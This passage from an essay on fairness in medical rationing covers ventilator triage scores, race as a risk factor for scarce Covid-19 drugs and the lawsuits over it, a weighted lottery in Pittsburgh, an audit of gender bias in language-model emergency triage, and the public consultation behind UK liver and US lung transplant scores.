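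Miller's patients were treated before Covid-19, but two studies of Covid-19 patients had similar results. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 people admitted to Yale's hospitals in 2020 and found that Black patients had higher odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients at another large health system also scored higher, but did not die significantly more often. Choosing a different score might not help. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other scores all overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

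The SOFA score may also predict death too poorly to guide rationing. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. The sample was built so that 90% of admissions involved Covid-19. None of the hospitals ran out of ventilators, so the team could see what happened to people whom a crisis plan might have refused. In the ten hospitals around St. Louis used for testing, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54 for predicting death, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and New York's three tiers had an AUC of 0.51.

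Adding age raised the AUC to 0.62. Their formula is

combined score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA,

so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 18.5, and a 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets 13.1. New York's tiers would put the 70-year-old first, whereas the combined score favours the 30-year-old. Among the St. Louis patients, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of those under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die. The real figures were 5% and 31%. Age also brought the prediction for Black patients nearer the truth, but only from 13.6% to 13.4%, when 12.0% died.

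Many states had removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, which enforces anti-discrimination law in health care. Hermsen and colleagues argue that restoring it would save more lives and be fairer. An older patient could object, much as critics of race-aware equations do, that the formula scores her by the average of a group she didn't choose. The reply is that ignoring age also harms people, mostly young patients whom SOFA wrongly rates as likely to die. An AUC of 0.62 is still poor for this kind of decision, whether or not the score includes age.

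### Four principles and three patients

Better prediction would not settle who should come first, because that depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve. This is true, for example, when three patients need the only free ventilator and all will die without it.

| Patient | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Years of life expected after survival | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
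| Retired teacher, 74 | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Cook, 50 | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Student, 22, with a serious lung disease | 30% | 25 | 7.5 |

The next table shows whom each of four principles would choose, and the result if the same choice arose 100 times.

| Principle | Order | Lives saved | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Teacher, cook, student | 80 | 800 |
| Save the most years of life | Cook, teacher, student | 60 | 1,800 |
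| Priority to the worst off | Student, cook, teacher | 30 | 750 |
| Equal chances by lottery | One in three each | 57 | 1,117 |

The crisis plans rest mainly on the first principle, which gives the teacher's ten years the same weight as the cook's thirty. Its supporters regard this as its main strength, since nobody's life counts for less. Counting years instead favours the young, but it also disadvantages people whose lives have been shortened by illness or poverty. The student loses under both principles, partly because of a disease that was itself bad luck.

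"Worst off" can mean the sickest patient or the one who has had the least life so far. The student is both, but if the teacher had been the sickest, the two meanings would favor different patients. The sickest patient may be the one a ventilator helps least. Giving it to the youngest can be defended as giving everyone a chance to grow old. A lottery ignores these differences and saves 23 fewer lives per 100 than the first principle, but that figure assumes the hospital knows the patients' chances. If a hospital's tiers predict death about as well as guessing, it would lose very few lives by drawing lots and would avoid the racial error in the score.

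### Why counselling one patient is different

If three ventilators were free, the same estimates would help each patient decide whether to accept one. The doctor would tell the teacher that she has an 80% chance, and she would weigh that against weeks of sedation and a slow recovery. Another patient with the same chance might refuse. The cook's estimate would not affect the teacher's decision. Kent and colleagues therefore see no role for group fairness here, just as Paulus and Kent saw none in the statin decision.

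Once the three compete for one ventilator, the prediction becomes polar, and an error in the cook's estimate can lead to the teacher's death. Even if every estimate is correct, she may object to the hospital counting years of life, or using her age to predict them. Kent and colleagues note that if every year counts equally, prediction will systematically favour the young over the old and, in Covid-19, presumably women over men. It could also disadvantage racial groups whose members die younger for social reasons.

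Predicting survival raises a problem whichever principle a hospital chooses. To save the most lives, the hospital needs to know how much a ventilator improves each patient's chance of survival. Suppose a cook has a 60% chance with a ventilator and a 40% chance without one, while a ventilator would raise a student's chance by 30 percentage points. The student should come first, because the cook would gain only 20 points. Doctors can seldom estimate survival without treatment from ordinary records, so rationing plans use survival with treatment and assume that everyone would do equally badly without it.

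Predicting that treatment is futile is nearly as hard. One proposed standard calls a treatment futile if it has failed in the last 100 similar cases, which lets a doctor be confident that no more than about 3% of such patients would survive. Kent and colleagues report that prediction models almost never meet that standard. If doctors treated frail patients less aggressively in the past and more of them died as a result, a model trained on those records will underestimate frail patients' chances with full treatment, and using it could lead doctors to refuse them care. Covid-19 treatment was also improving, so data a few months old could make patients' prospects look worse than they were.

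Kent and colleagues recommend simple models that anyone can inspect and that hospitals update often. SOFA is simple, and because anyone can inspect it, Miller's and Hermsen's teams could find its faults. But hospitals planned to ration by it before anyone had checked it for this use in enough patients.

### Race as a risk factor for scarce medicines

States did use predicted risk to ration new Covid-19 medicines. By late 2021 US regulators had authorised the antiviral pills Paxlovid and molnupiravir and the antibody sotrovimab for patients at high risk of severe illness, but supplies were short at first. On 27 December 2021 New York State's health department told doctors to sort eligible patients into five groups by age, vaccination and risk factors, and to count "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor. New York City's health department sent the advice to 75,000 email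 addresses, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Roberts v. Bassett* (2022).

Other places used points to decide who qualified for treatment. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022) reports that Utah had required 7.5 points for unvaccinated patients and 10 for vaccinated ones. Patients got half a point for each decade of age, one or two for each of certain illnesses, one for being male and two for being a person of colour, which therefore counted as much as 40 years of age. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that the hospital group SSM Health required 20 points and gave seven to anyone who was not white. Minnesota gave two points for race, and Wisconsin barred race as a factor.

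*Litigation Challenges Prioritization of Race or Ethnicity in Allocating COVID-19 Therapies* (Lytle, 2022) reports the medical evidence New York gave in court to defend its policy of considering race and ethnicity when allocating treatment. Compared with White people, Black people were 2.5 times as likely to go to hospital with Covid-19 and Hispanic people 2.4 times as likely. Black people were 1.7 times as likely to die and Hispanic people 1.9 times as likely. But among patients with Covid-19, Black patients were 22.4% less likely than White patients to receive antibody treatment, and Hispanic patients 57.7% less likely. The American Medical Association and other professional bodies supported the policy in a brief to the court, citing segregated housing, poorer access to care and working conditions.

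The ratios for hospital stays and deaths compare whole populations, so they include the greater chance of catching the virus at work or in a crowded home. They are not quite right for this decision because the medicines went to people who already had the virus. The Petrie-Flom Center's *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapies* (2022) makes the same distinction, arguing that exposure matters for vaccines but should not decide who gets most therapies.

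Utah had better evidence, from more than 100,000 residents who had tested positive. Among them, people of colour were 35% to 50% more likely to go to hospital. That supports giving race some weight, but two points look like too many given how steeply the risk of severe Covid-19 rises with age. The score also gave the same two points to groups with different risks. In newer state figures, the extra risk was 40% or more for Latino patients, 50% for Asian Americans, 80% for Indigenous people and 130% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

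Critics objected to using race at all, as well as to the weight it was given. FactCheck.org's *Trump on 'Race-Based Medicine' for COVID-19* (2022) reports that the writers John Judis and Ruy Teixeira attributed most of the racial gap, probably, to class, meaning income, education, occupation, insurance and housing. They said no study that adjusted for such factors clearly showed a higher risk from ancestry. In their view, a rich Hispanic patient could get a pill ahead of a poor White patient at greater risk. They wanted age and illness to decide who got the medicines, and class to guide where governments spend money on access.

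Kent, Ladin and Duru replied in April 2022 with *Equal treatment for equal risk*, published in STAT, a health news site. They argue that leaving race out of the calculation does not treat Black and White people equally, because it ignores causes of risk that are more common among Black people. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient have the same age, vaccinations and recorded illnesses, but unrecorded causes give them real risks of 6% and 4%. A race-free score gives both the same number, somewhere in between. A second White patient with one more recorded illness and a real risk of 5% may then rank ahead of the Black patient, despite being at lower risk.

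This is the argument for race-aware prediction from the lung-screening and statin cases, applied to an access decision. It is stronger here because Coots and colleagues found that race adds much more when capacity sets the threshold. However, Paulus and Kent's objection to using race also applies. Using race makes a patient wait because of his group, but without it a sicker patient waits because the records leave out what made her sick. Recording the missing causes would ease the conflict, but nobody could do that in the few weeks of a winter wave.

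### The lawsuits and their outcome

William Jacobson, a law professor at Cornell, sued New York State in January 2022. Jonathan Roberts and Charles Vavruska, two New York City residents, sued the state and the city soon afterwards. All three are White and not Hispanic. They claimed the policy violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and Jacobson also relied on civil rights laws that bind programmes with federal funding. Roberts and Vavruska gave the example of two unvaccinated 64-year-olds with diabetes, one of whom would get priority because she was Black.

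The state replied that it had issued guidance, not a scoring system, that doctors still made the decisions, and that the expected shortage had not occurred. The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Brief for Respondent* (2023) gives a slightly different account, in which there was a shortage and the guidance applied for five weeks but ended before Roberts and Vavruska sued.

Two federal judges dismissed the cases in March and April 2022, and the appeals court agreed that November. The court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an actual or imminent injury. To be harmed by the policy, each would have had to catch Covid-19 during a shortage, develop qualifying symptoms, seek treatment in time and meet a doctor who refused or delayed it because of race. The appeals judges stressed that they had not considered whether the policy was lawful. One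 of them, José Cabranes, added that such guidance might raise "portentous legal issues" if someone with standing challenged it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Roberts v. McDonald* on 30 June 2023. Alito (2023) agreed because the shortage was over. In a statement that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, he wrote that governments may not use race as a "convenient or rough proxy" for another trait, and that New York's reference to social inequities would not have justified refusing anyone treatment. He saw a strong case for prompt review if any government rationed by race again. His statement does not bind other courts, but a health department planning for the next shortage would be unwise to ignore it.

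America First Legal, a conservative group, threatened to sue Utah and Minnesota, and the television host Tucker Carlson attacked their policies on air. Both states removed race from their scoring before any court ruled. Minnesota did so on 12 January 2022 without explaining why. Utah removed both race and sex nine days later, citing "legal concerns", on the day it released the figures showing a stronger link between race and severe illness. It promised to put medicines in places that communities of color could easily reach, but did not publish its new point values.

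### Asking the community in Pittsburgh

In Utah and Minnesota, public argument, mainly from broadcasters and lawyers, changed the rules only after officials had published them. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center health system involved community representatives in writing its rules. In December 2021 it learned that it would get 450 doses of an antibody that protects people with weak immune systems from Covid-19. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an advisory group of clinicians, community stakeholders and outreach specialists designed the allocation in two weeks of online meetings.

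The group rejected both first come, first served and nomination by doctors, because they would favour people who already had good access to care. It chose a lottery among the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems. Pennsylvania did not allow hospitals to consider race directly, so the group gave two entries instead of one to anyone from a disadvantaged neighbourhood, as measured by an index of income, education, employment and housing. The health system also opened 22 sites for the injections, arranged transport and wrote its explanations in plain language.

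As the group intended, the double entry helped patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who made up 29.1% of the 450 winners, compared with 16.6% in a simulated lottery without weights. The share of Black winners rose less, from 7.1% to 9.1%, because most of the people who gained an entry were White. Black patients were three times as likely as White patients to live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, but they made up only 342 of the 1,800 patients who did. Judis and Teixeira would probably approve of that result, and Kent, Ladin and Duru might ask how much of the extra risk among Black patients the index had missed.

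Only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug, while 181 declined it and 86 did not answer repeated calls. Among White winners, 118 of 402 (29%) received it, compared with 3 of 41 Black winners (7%). Black patients therefore made up 2.4% of recipients, well below their 7.1% share of eligible patients. Winners from disadvantaged neighbourhoods received the drug about as often as other winners, so distance and cost do not seem to explain the racial gap. McCreary and colleagues do not report how many community members sat on the advisory group or what they proposed, and two weeks was little time to find out whether Black patients would want a new drug from this hospital. Supplies soon improved, and the hospital eventually offered the antibody to every patient in the lottery.

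### The queue in the emergency department

Emergency departments ration care by predicted urgency every day. Americans make more than 150 million emergency visits a year. A nurse assesses each arriving patient and, in most US hospitals, assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 for someone who needs resuscitation to 5 for someone who can safely wait. As in the radiologist's queue, moving one patient forward makes others wait longer.

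Human triage has its own bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites evidence that women with heart attacks and related emergencies wait longer for assessment than men, and that Black patients are given less urgent triage levels and wait longer than White patients in matched cases. Hospitals are now testing large language models to aid triage, a use that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk. In an earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, a language model rated identical cases as less urgent about 2.1% more often when the patient was female.

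Young and Matthews tested five models from different companies. They built 9,368 short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each included the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, plus an invented first name. For 9,346 of these, they made a second version with only the sex and name changed. Each model assigned a level to every description under four sets of instructions, which gave 374,275 results. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions got different levels. The last column shows the flip rate after the researchers removed name, age and sex.

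| Model | Flip rate | Flips against the woman for each flip against the man | Flip rate without name, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance that a flip rate above 5% would show sensitivity to gender, and all five models exceeded it. The last column casts doubt on that test. With name, age and sex removed, the two twins should be identical text, so the remaining flips look like random variation in the model's answers. Nemotron-3-Super gives different levels to apparently identical patients more than half the time, which is a good reason not to let it order a queue but is not gender bias. The researchers measured random variation directly only for Gemini-3-Flash,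 where it was 0.4%.

The direction of the flips is better evidence. Of every 100 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent in about eight and the man less urgent in about four, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the model passed the usual group checks, demographic parity and calibration. The share of patients it placed in the two most urgent levels differed between men and women by only 2.4 percentage points, within the researchers' limit of five, and women and men at the same level were admitted to hospital at nearly the same rate. An auditor who used only those checks would have approved a model that put some women behind men with the same symptoms.

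Telling the models to ignore demographics hardly changed DeepSeek-V3.1's bias, and made GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 flip about three times as often or more. Asking them to reason step by step reduced agreement with the nurses' levels for all five models. Removing the name, age and sex worked best for Gemini-3-Flash and only slightly reduced its agreement with the nurses. The same change stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 from favouring men, but its agreement fell more. Age matters medically, so a hospital would want to keep it, but restoring it for DeepSeek-V3.1 raised the ratio of flips against women from 1.00 to 1.25.

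A larger fault, which affected both sexes, was that all five models rarely used the most urgent level. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate, assigned it to 1.6% of cases, compared with 16.8% for nurses, and put 78% of the nurses' most urgent cases one level down. If a model assigned every patient to level 2, the department would have to treat them in order of arrival.

The audit measures agreement with nurses who may underrate women, and a written description leaves out how a patient looks, breathes and walks. The sample also contained many more critical cases than arrive on a normal day. None of the five models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so their error rates may not apply to newer ones. A hospital considering a model for triage could repeat the test on its own cases, running each description through the model several times to measure random variation before comparing women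 with men.

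## Liver and lung transplant scores: what consultation settled and what it missed

Transplant services write their rules years in advance, so they have time to ask patients what the rules should aim for, unlike triage nurses, who have minutes to rank patients. The United Kingdom uses a score to allocate about half of its donated livers, and the United States uses one to allocate lungs. Both scores depend on predicted survival, and patients in both countries have objected to the results. The American network asked patients and clinicians to help set the weights in its score before it took effect in 2023. The British service introduced its score in 2018 and surveyed patients about the score's aims in 2025.

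### How the liver score works

Before 2018, the UK offered each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and doctors there gave it to the patient they judged to need it most (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the service, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. For livers from donors who died of a brain injury, a computer now compares adults on the whole national list and offers each liver to the one with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. When a donor died because the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still choose the recipient.

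The score comes from two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient would survive with the liver on offer, and the other how long the same patient would survive on the waiting list without one. Both look only five years ahead:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

The highest possible score is about 1,826, the number of days in five years. A patient's score changes from one liver to the next because the donor's age and health affect the first prediction.

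The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the NHS considered three goals for the scheme. Under need, the sickest patients come first. Under utility, the liver goes to whoever will live longest with it. The NHS chose the third goal, benefit, under which the liver goes to whoever will gain the most extra life. The table compares the goals for two imaginary patients, treating the predictions as certain.

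| Goal | Woman, 63 | Man, 34 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: years left without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 | Woman |
| Utility: years left with a transplant | 12 | 28 | Man |
| Benefit, counting only the next five years | 4.3 | 2.6 | Woman |
| Benefit, counting the rest of their lives | 11.3 | 25.6 | Man |

Choosing benefit over need does not change the order of these two patients if the calculation stops at five years, but removing that limit reverses it. The developers chose the limit because they had little longer-term data when they set up the scheme, yet it affects who gets a liver as much as the choice of goal does.

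A defender of the limit can say that the man has 2.4 years to receive another liver, while the woman will probably die without this one. Predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they go. Counting every remaining year would also favour the young, as the ventilator example showed.

### Older patients ahead of younger ones

Researchers tested the score on 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. They compared patients aged 60 or over with patients aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill according to UKELD, a British measure of liver disease based on blood tests, with a median of 56 in each. The other medians were:

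| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same in the two groups, since most patients of any age live through most of the five years. The difference in scores comes almost entirely from predicted survival on the waiting list, where age is treated as a strong sign of approaching death. The scheme therefore ranks these patients largely by how soon they are predicted to die without a transplant, which is closer to ranking by need than the scheme's name suggests.

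Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The equivalent American and continental European scores did not rank patients by age.

Age raises the risk of death, but waiting-list records may exaggerate how much. A patient who receives a liver drops out of the data on survival without one. If doctors quickly gave transplants to young patients who deteriorated, the records would contain few deaths among the young, and a model trained on them would overestimate how long young patients can wait. The researchers warned that such biases and the short follow-up might make the predicted benefits inaccurate, but did not measure the size of the error.

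Death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages after 2018, so the scheme looks fairer by that measure even though younger patients wait longer. The evidence that it reduced total deaths is weaker. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The later figures include the pandemic, when the service suspended the scheme for more than three months.

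The scheme posed a different problem for patients with liver cancer. In March 2023 five researchers described its output as "implausible" in the title of a letter in *The Lancet*. Patient organisations later cited the letter when writing about an unintended consequence for people with cancer. Cancer is hard to score this way because the liver may still work fairly well, and blood tests for liver failure do not show how fast the tumour is growing. The service adjusted the calculation, but in April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

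The scheme does not use survival predictions for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can make life miserable even when death is not near. It sets aside about a tenth of the livers that reach this stage for this group and ranks the patients by waiting time. They make up about a tenth of the adults who join the list for a planned transplant, so the rule comes close to demographic parity between them and everyone else.

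### Who approved the liver score and how it changed

The allocation policy comes from the Liver Advisory Group, a committee of NHS Blood and Transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant says that a policy review committee approved such policies until 2020, and that an internal group responsible for clinical audit and risk has done so since. Liver doctors monitor the results. The work was fairly open by the standards of clinical scores. The advisory group's membership and its minutes since 2016 are public, according to evidence given to the Infected Blood Inquiry, which examined contaminated NHS blood. But the minutes don't explain why a particular patient received a liver.

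The service made several technical repairs. In September 2019 an untested change, introduced by accident alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes, affected which patients the computer listed for offers, and staff removed it after eight days. In October 2022 statisticians re-estimated both survival models. In May 2023 the service stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. That factor was statistically significant, so removing it required a judgement about what the score ought to count.

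The broader review began in 2024. In *Your voice matters* (2025), the British Liver Trust invited transplant recipients, people on the waiting list and their families to complete a survey about the scheme's overall goals as well as how it was working.

Seven patient organisations responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood. The organisations argued that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people, and that patients could not see how much weight each factor carried. They asked the service to publish the calculation after independent review, reconsider how it used age and count quality of life. One recipient had waited over three years and by the second year could do little except sleep on the sofa. Another, listed because of constant itching, could barely sleep.

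The service presented draft recommendations to charities and patients on 23 September 2025, as PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced, and six days later *NLOS* welcomed most of them. The draft recommended a score that is based on need, includes measures of quality of life and does not use age unadjusted. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. PSC Support warned that a score based only on risk of death would still miss much of what its members suffer. It also objected that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

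NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that by November 2025 statisticians were studying what effects the recommendations would have. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The review and its implementation thus involved people from both sides of the dispute. Douglas Thorburn, who led the review, had helped write the paper presenting the original score, and Rowe had co-written the critical letter in *The Lancet*.

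The service also recruited patient partners for the advisory groups on every solid organ, and changed the rules so that a meeting is valid only if they attend. A patient partner can ask about a choice like the five-year limit while the committee is still making it, rather than in a survey seven years later.

### The lung score and its weights

The American network, by contrast, changed its lung rules because the old system sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. A patient just outside the circle could rank behind a much less urgent patient just inside it. The new system instead adds up points for every factor, an approach the network calls continuous distribution. OPTN (2021) told its board that lungs would be the first organ to use it.

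The Composite Allocation Score is a weighted sum of a candidate's ratings on each factor. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights before and after an emergency change that the network's board approved in November 2025.

| Component | Who gets points | Weight from 2023 | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | People unlikely to survive a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
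| Survival after transplant | People likely to survive five years with one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | People whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Children (20 points) and people who once donated an organ (5) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | People close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

In the 2023 version, 50 of the 100 points concerned survival, 40 went to people who might otherwise be disadvantaged or whom the network wished to favour, and 10 concerned logistics. The network had to base such numbers on people's values, because no dataset could show that being under 18 should be worth 20 points, or four-fifths of the points available for urgency.

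### From pairwise comparisons to weights

The network used the analytic hierarchy process, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several goals. Participants compare goals two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Suppose a participant considers three goals: urgency (helping people close to death), long survival after the transplant, and priority for children. She judges urgency twice as important as long survival and four times as important as priority for children, and long survival three times as important as priority for children. Each row below shows how one goal compares with the others.

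| Goal | Against urgency | Against long survival | Against children | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Long survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Priority for children | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.44 | 12% |

Multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives a typical advantage for each goal, and dividing each result by their total, 3.58, turns them into percentages. Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is worth twice as much as long survival and four times as much as priority for children, long survival should be worth twice as much as priority for children, but she said three times. The method smooths out small inconsistencies like this one and can detect large ones.

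If another participant's answers give weights of 20%, 20% and 60%, the average of the two sets is 38%, 26% and 36%. This average lies between their views, though neither participant holds it, and the network has to use a single formula.

OPTN (2020) reports that nearly 200 people completed the exercise between August and October 2020. More than half worked in transplantation, with 44% being professionals at transplant hospitals and 9% working for the organisations that recover donated organs. Another 31%, or about 60 people, were patients.

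The lung committee's members also disagreed with one another. OPTN (2020) describes a meeting on 21 October at which they compared their preferences, two days before they repeated the exercise. OPTN (2020) reports that they then learned that giving more weight to survival after transplant would move older candidates down, because the model predicted shorter survival with increasing age from 45. The chair asked why the decline started at 45 when newer data suggested 55. A participant who just wants lungs to last as long as possible has no reason to ask at what age the model's predictions should start to fall.

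The exercise informed the weights but did not determine them. Valapour et al. report that several rounds of work on people's preferences led to weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access, and that the committee then asked for further analysis. The policy that took effect kept the 15% but gave patient access 25%. These weights are some evidence of how people trade off access against total benefit. Under either version, participants and committee members were willing to give up some expected survival to help children and people who are hard to match. The weights do not show what the general public would choose, because so many of the participants were professionals.

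A factor's effect on the ranking depends on how much it varies between candidates as well as on its weight, so even a large weight changes little if the factor hardly varies. For example, survival after transplant is half of the liver score's calculation but differed by only 26 days between the two age groups. Participants who give a goal 25% of the weight may therefore expect it to matter much more, or much less, than it does.

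### Blood type O and the emergency change

Patients with blood type O can normally receive only type O organs, but patients of other types can receive them too. The old lung rules gave priority to candidates with the same blood type as the donor, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. The new score replaced this priority with points.

In a public comment of May 2026 on the HRSA page, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the lung score took effect in March 2023, because the modelling had underestimated the effect of removing the old priority. In September 2023 the network raised the points for type O to 5, and transplant rates improved. The participants in the 2020 exercise had probably never meant to disadvantage type O patients. They had been asked what mattered, and no answer could have revealed the modelling error.

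The November 2025 change then reduced these points to 4.7. HRSA had found that hospitals and organ recovery organisations were more often offering lungs outside the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new score. The board responded by raising the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and shrinking every other component in proportion. The table shows the effect on two imaginary adults whose ratings stay the same.

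| | Woman, 66, far from the donor | Man, 48, nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for urgency | 60% | 20% |
| Rating for survival after transplant | 30% | 60% |
| Rating for biology | 20% | 0% |
| Rating for distance | 30% | 80% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 28.5 | 28.0 |
| Score after the change | 28.6 | 30.9 |

The woman comes first under the 2023 weights and second after the change, although neither patient's health has changed. The board had a reason for the change, since lungs are easier to place when they travel a shorter distance and a rule that hospitals ignore doesn't protect anyone. But it acted before asking for public comment. Several commenters say that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and preferred to enforce the existing order. One anonymous commenter, apparently a transplant doctor, writes that offers outside the order have since fallen to their level before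 the score was introduced, and takes this as proof that the committee was right. The change itself could also have caused the fall.

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups formally asked the network to clarify its decision. According to William Simmons, a lung transplant recipient who submitted a comment, seventeen patient organisations had signed a letter opposing the decision by the time comments closed in May. He objects that initial modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list.

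Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital in Florida, argue that the score already disadvantaged older people and that the change makes this worse. About 48% of lung candidates are 60 or older. Many have pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that can kill quickly, and they often need lungs from far away.

British critics of the liver score make the opposite complaint, that it puts older patients first, although both scores use predicted survival over the five years after transplant. The lung score gives separate points for long survival after transplant, which puts older people at a disadvantage because they are predicted to live less long. In the liver score, predicted survival after transplant hardly varies by age, so older patients rank higher because they are more likely to die on the waiting list. Whether a score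 helps older people depends on how it combines its predictions, and a consultation on whether age should count would not settle how to combine them.

### What patients can add to a score

Estimating who will survive doesn't require patients' input, but patients can tell a committee whether survival is the right thing to count. The liver score counts a day of constant itching the same as a day of good health. This is a form of label bias, because survival measures the value of a transplant less well for people whose disease disables them for years than for people whose disease kills them quickly. A radiologist can find mislabeled X-rays by rereading reports, but an auditor could not find this bias by checking death records, because the records would look correct.

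PSC Support agrees with the review that there is no well-tested tool for measuring these patients' quality of life. NHS Blood and Transplant is working with researchers and charities on a questionnaire for recipients of all solid organs. A hospital that adds symptoms to the score will also have to rely on what patients report, and people competing for a liver have a reason to report worse symptoms. Independent assessment could limit this, but it would miss some of what patients feel.

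Consultation can also help patients who lose out to understand why. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than such explanations in medicine, because doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how they work. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, reply that this overlooks fairness in allocating scarce care, and use liver transplantation as their main example. They agree that accuracy helps a service get the most benefit from its organs, but argue that if nobody can explain a ranking, patients cannot check it for bias or hold anyone responsible for it.

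London's example is about treating one patient, whereas Rueda and colleagues are concerned with choosing between patients. Someone taking lithium can judge the drug by whether it helps, but a patient passed over for a liver sees only that it went to someone else, which doesn't show whether the score was right. Although the liver score is an ordinary statistical model and not a black box, patients could not see their own score or question it. PSC Support therefore believes an appeals process can work only if patients can see their scores.

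An explanation does not have to satisfy the person who receives it. A 34-year-old may understand exactly how the five-year limit put him second and still think the limit is wrong. He can then argue against it, which is more useful than suspecting that his doctors favoured another patient.

### Who is asked, and when

The people who answer a consultation are seldom typical of those it affects. The seven liver organisations collected 103 signatures for their statement in a week. Four of the seven represent people with a particular disease, but none is devoted to alcohol-related liver disease, a common reason for a transplant. Their objections to the score may still be correct, since the Edinburgh data support the one about age. But a committee that adopted all their requests would move some livers away from patients whom no one had represented. Consultations also tend to miss people who died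 waiting for a transplant and people whom no doctor ever referred. Sinha points out that a score cannot help patients before they join the list.

A committee can reduce this problem by recruiting participants instead of waiting for volunteers, and by reporting each group's answers separately. If patients give urgency twice as much weight as surgeons do, averaging their answers hides a disagreement that the committee ought to explain.

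People who oppose the same policy can still disagree about what should replace it. Sinha wants the network to reverse the November 2025 change to the lung score. Failing that, he would take the extra distance points entirely from the priority for children, cutting it from 20 points to 15. Parents who opposed the same change would presumably object to that cut. Consultation cannot resolve this disagreement, but it can show a committee which choices will need the strongest justification.

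The pairwise method also limits participants to a weighted sum, in which enough points for distance can outweigh any degree of urgency. Some may prefer a rule with a minimum, such as reducing the longest waits first and only then seeking the most benefit. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training build such rules. Participants could combine several fairness criteria, weight them, or apply a second criterion only if the first could not be met. They could also limit which facts a model may use.

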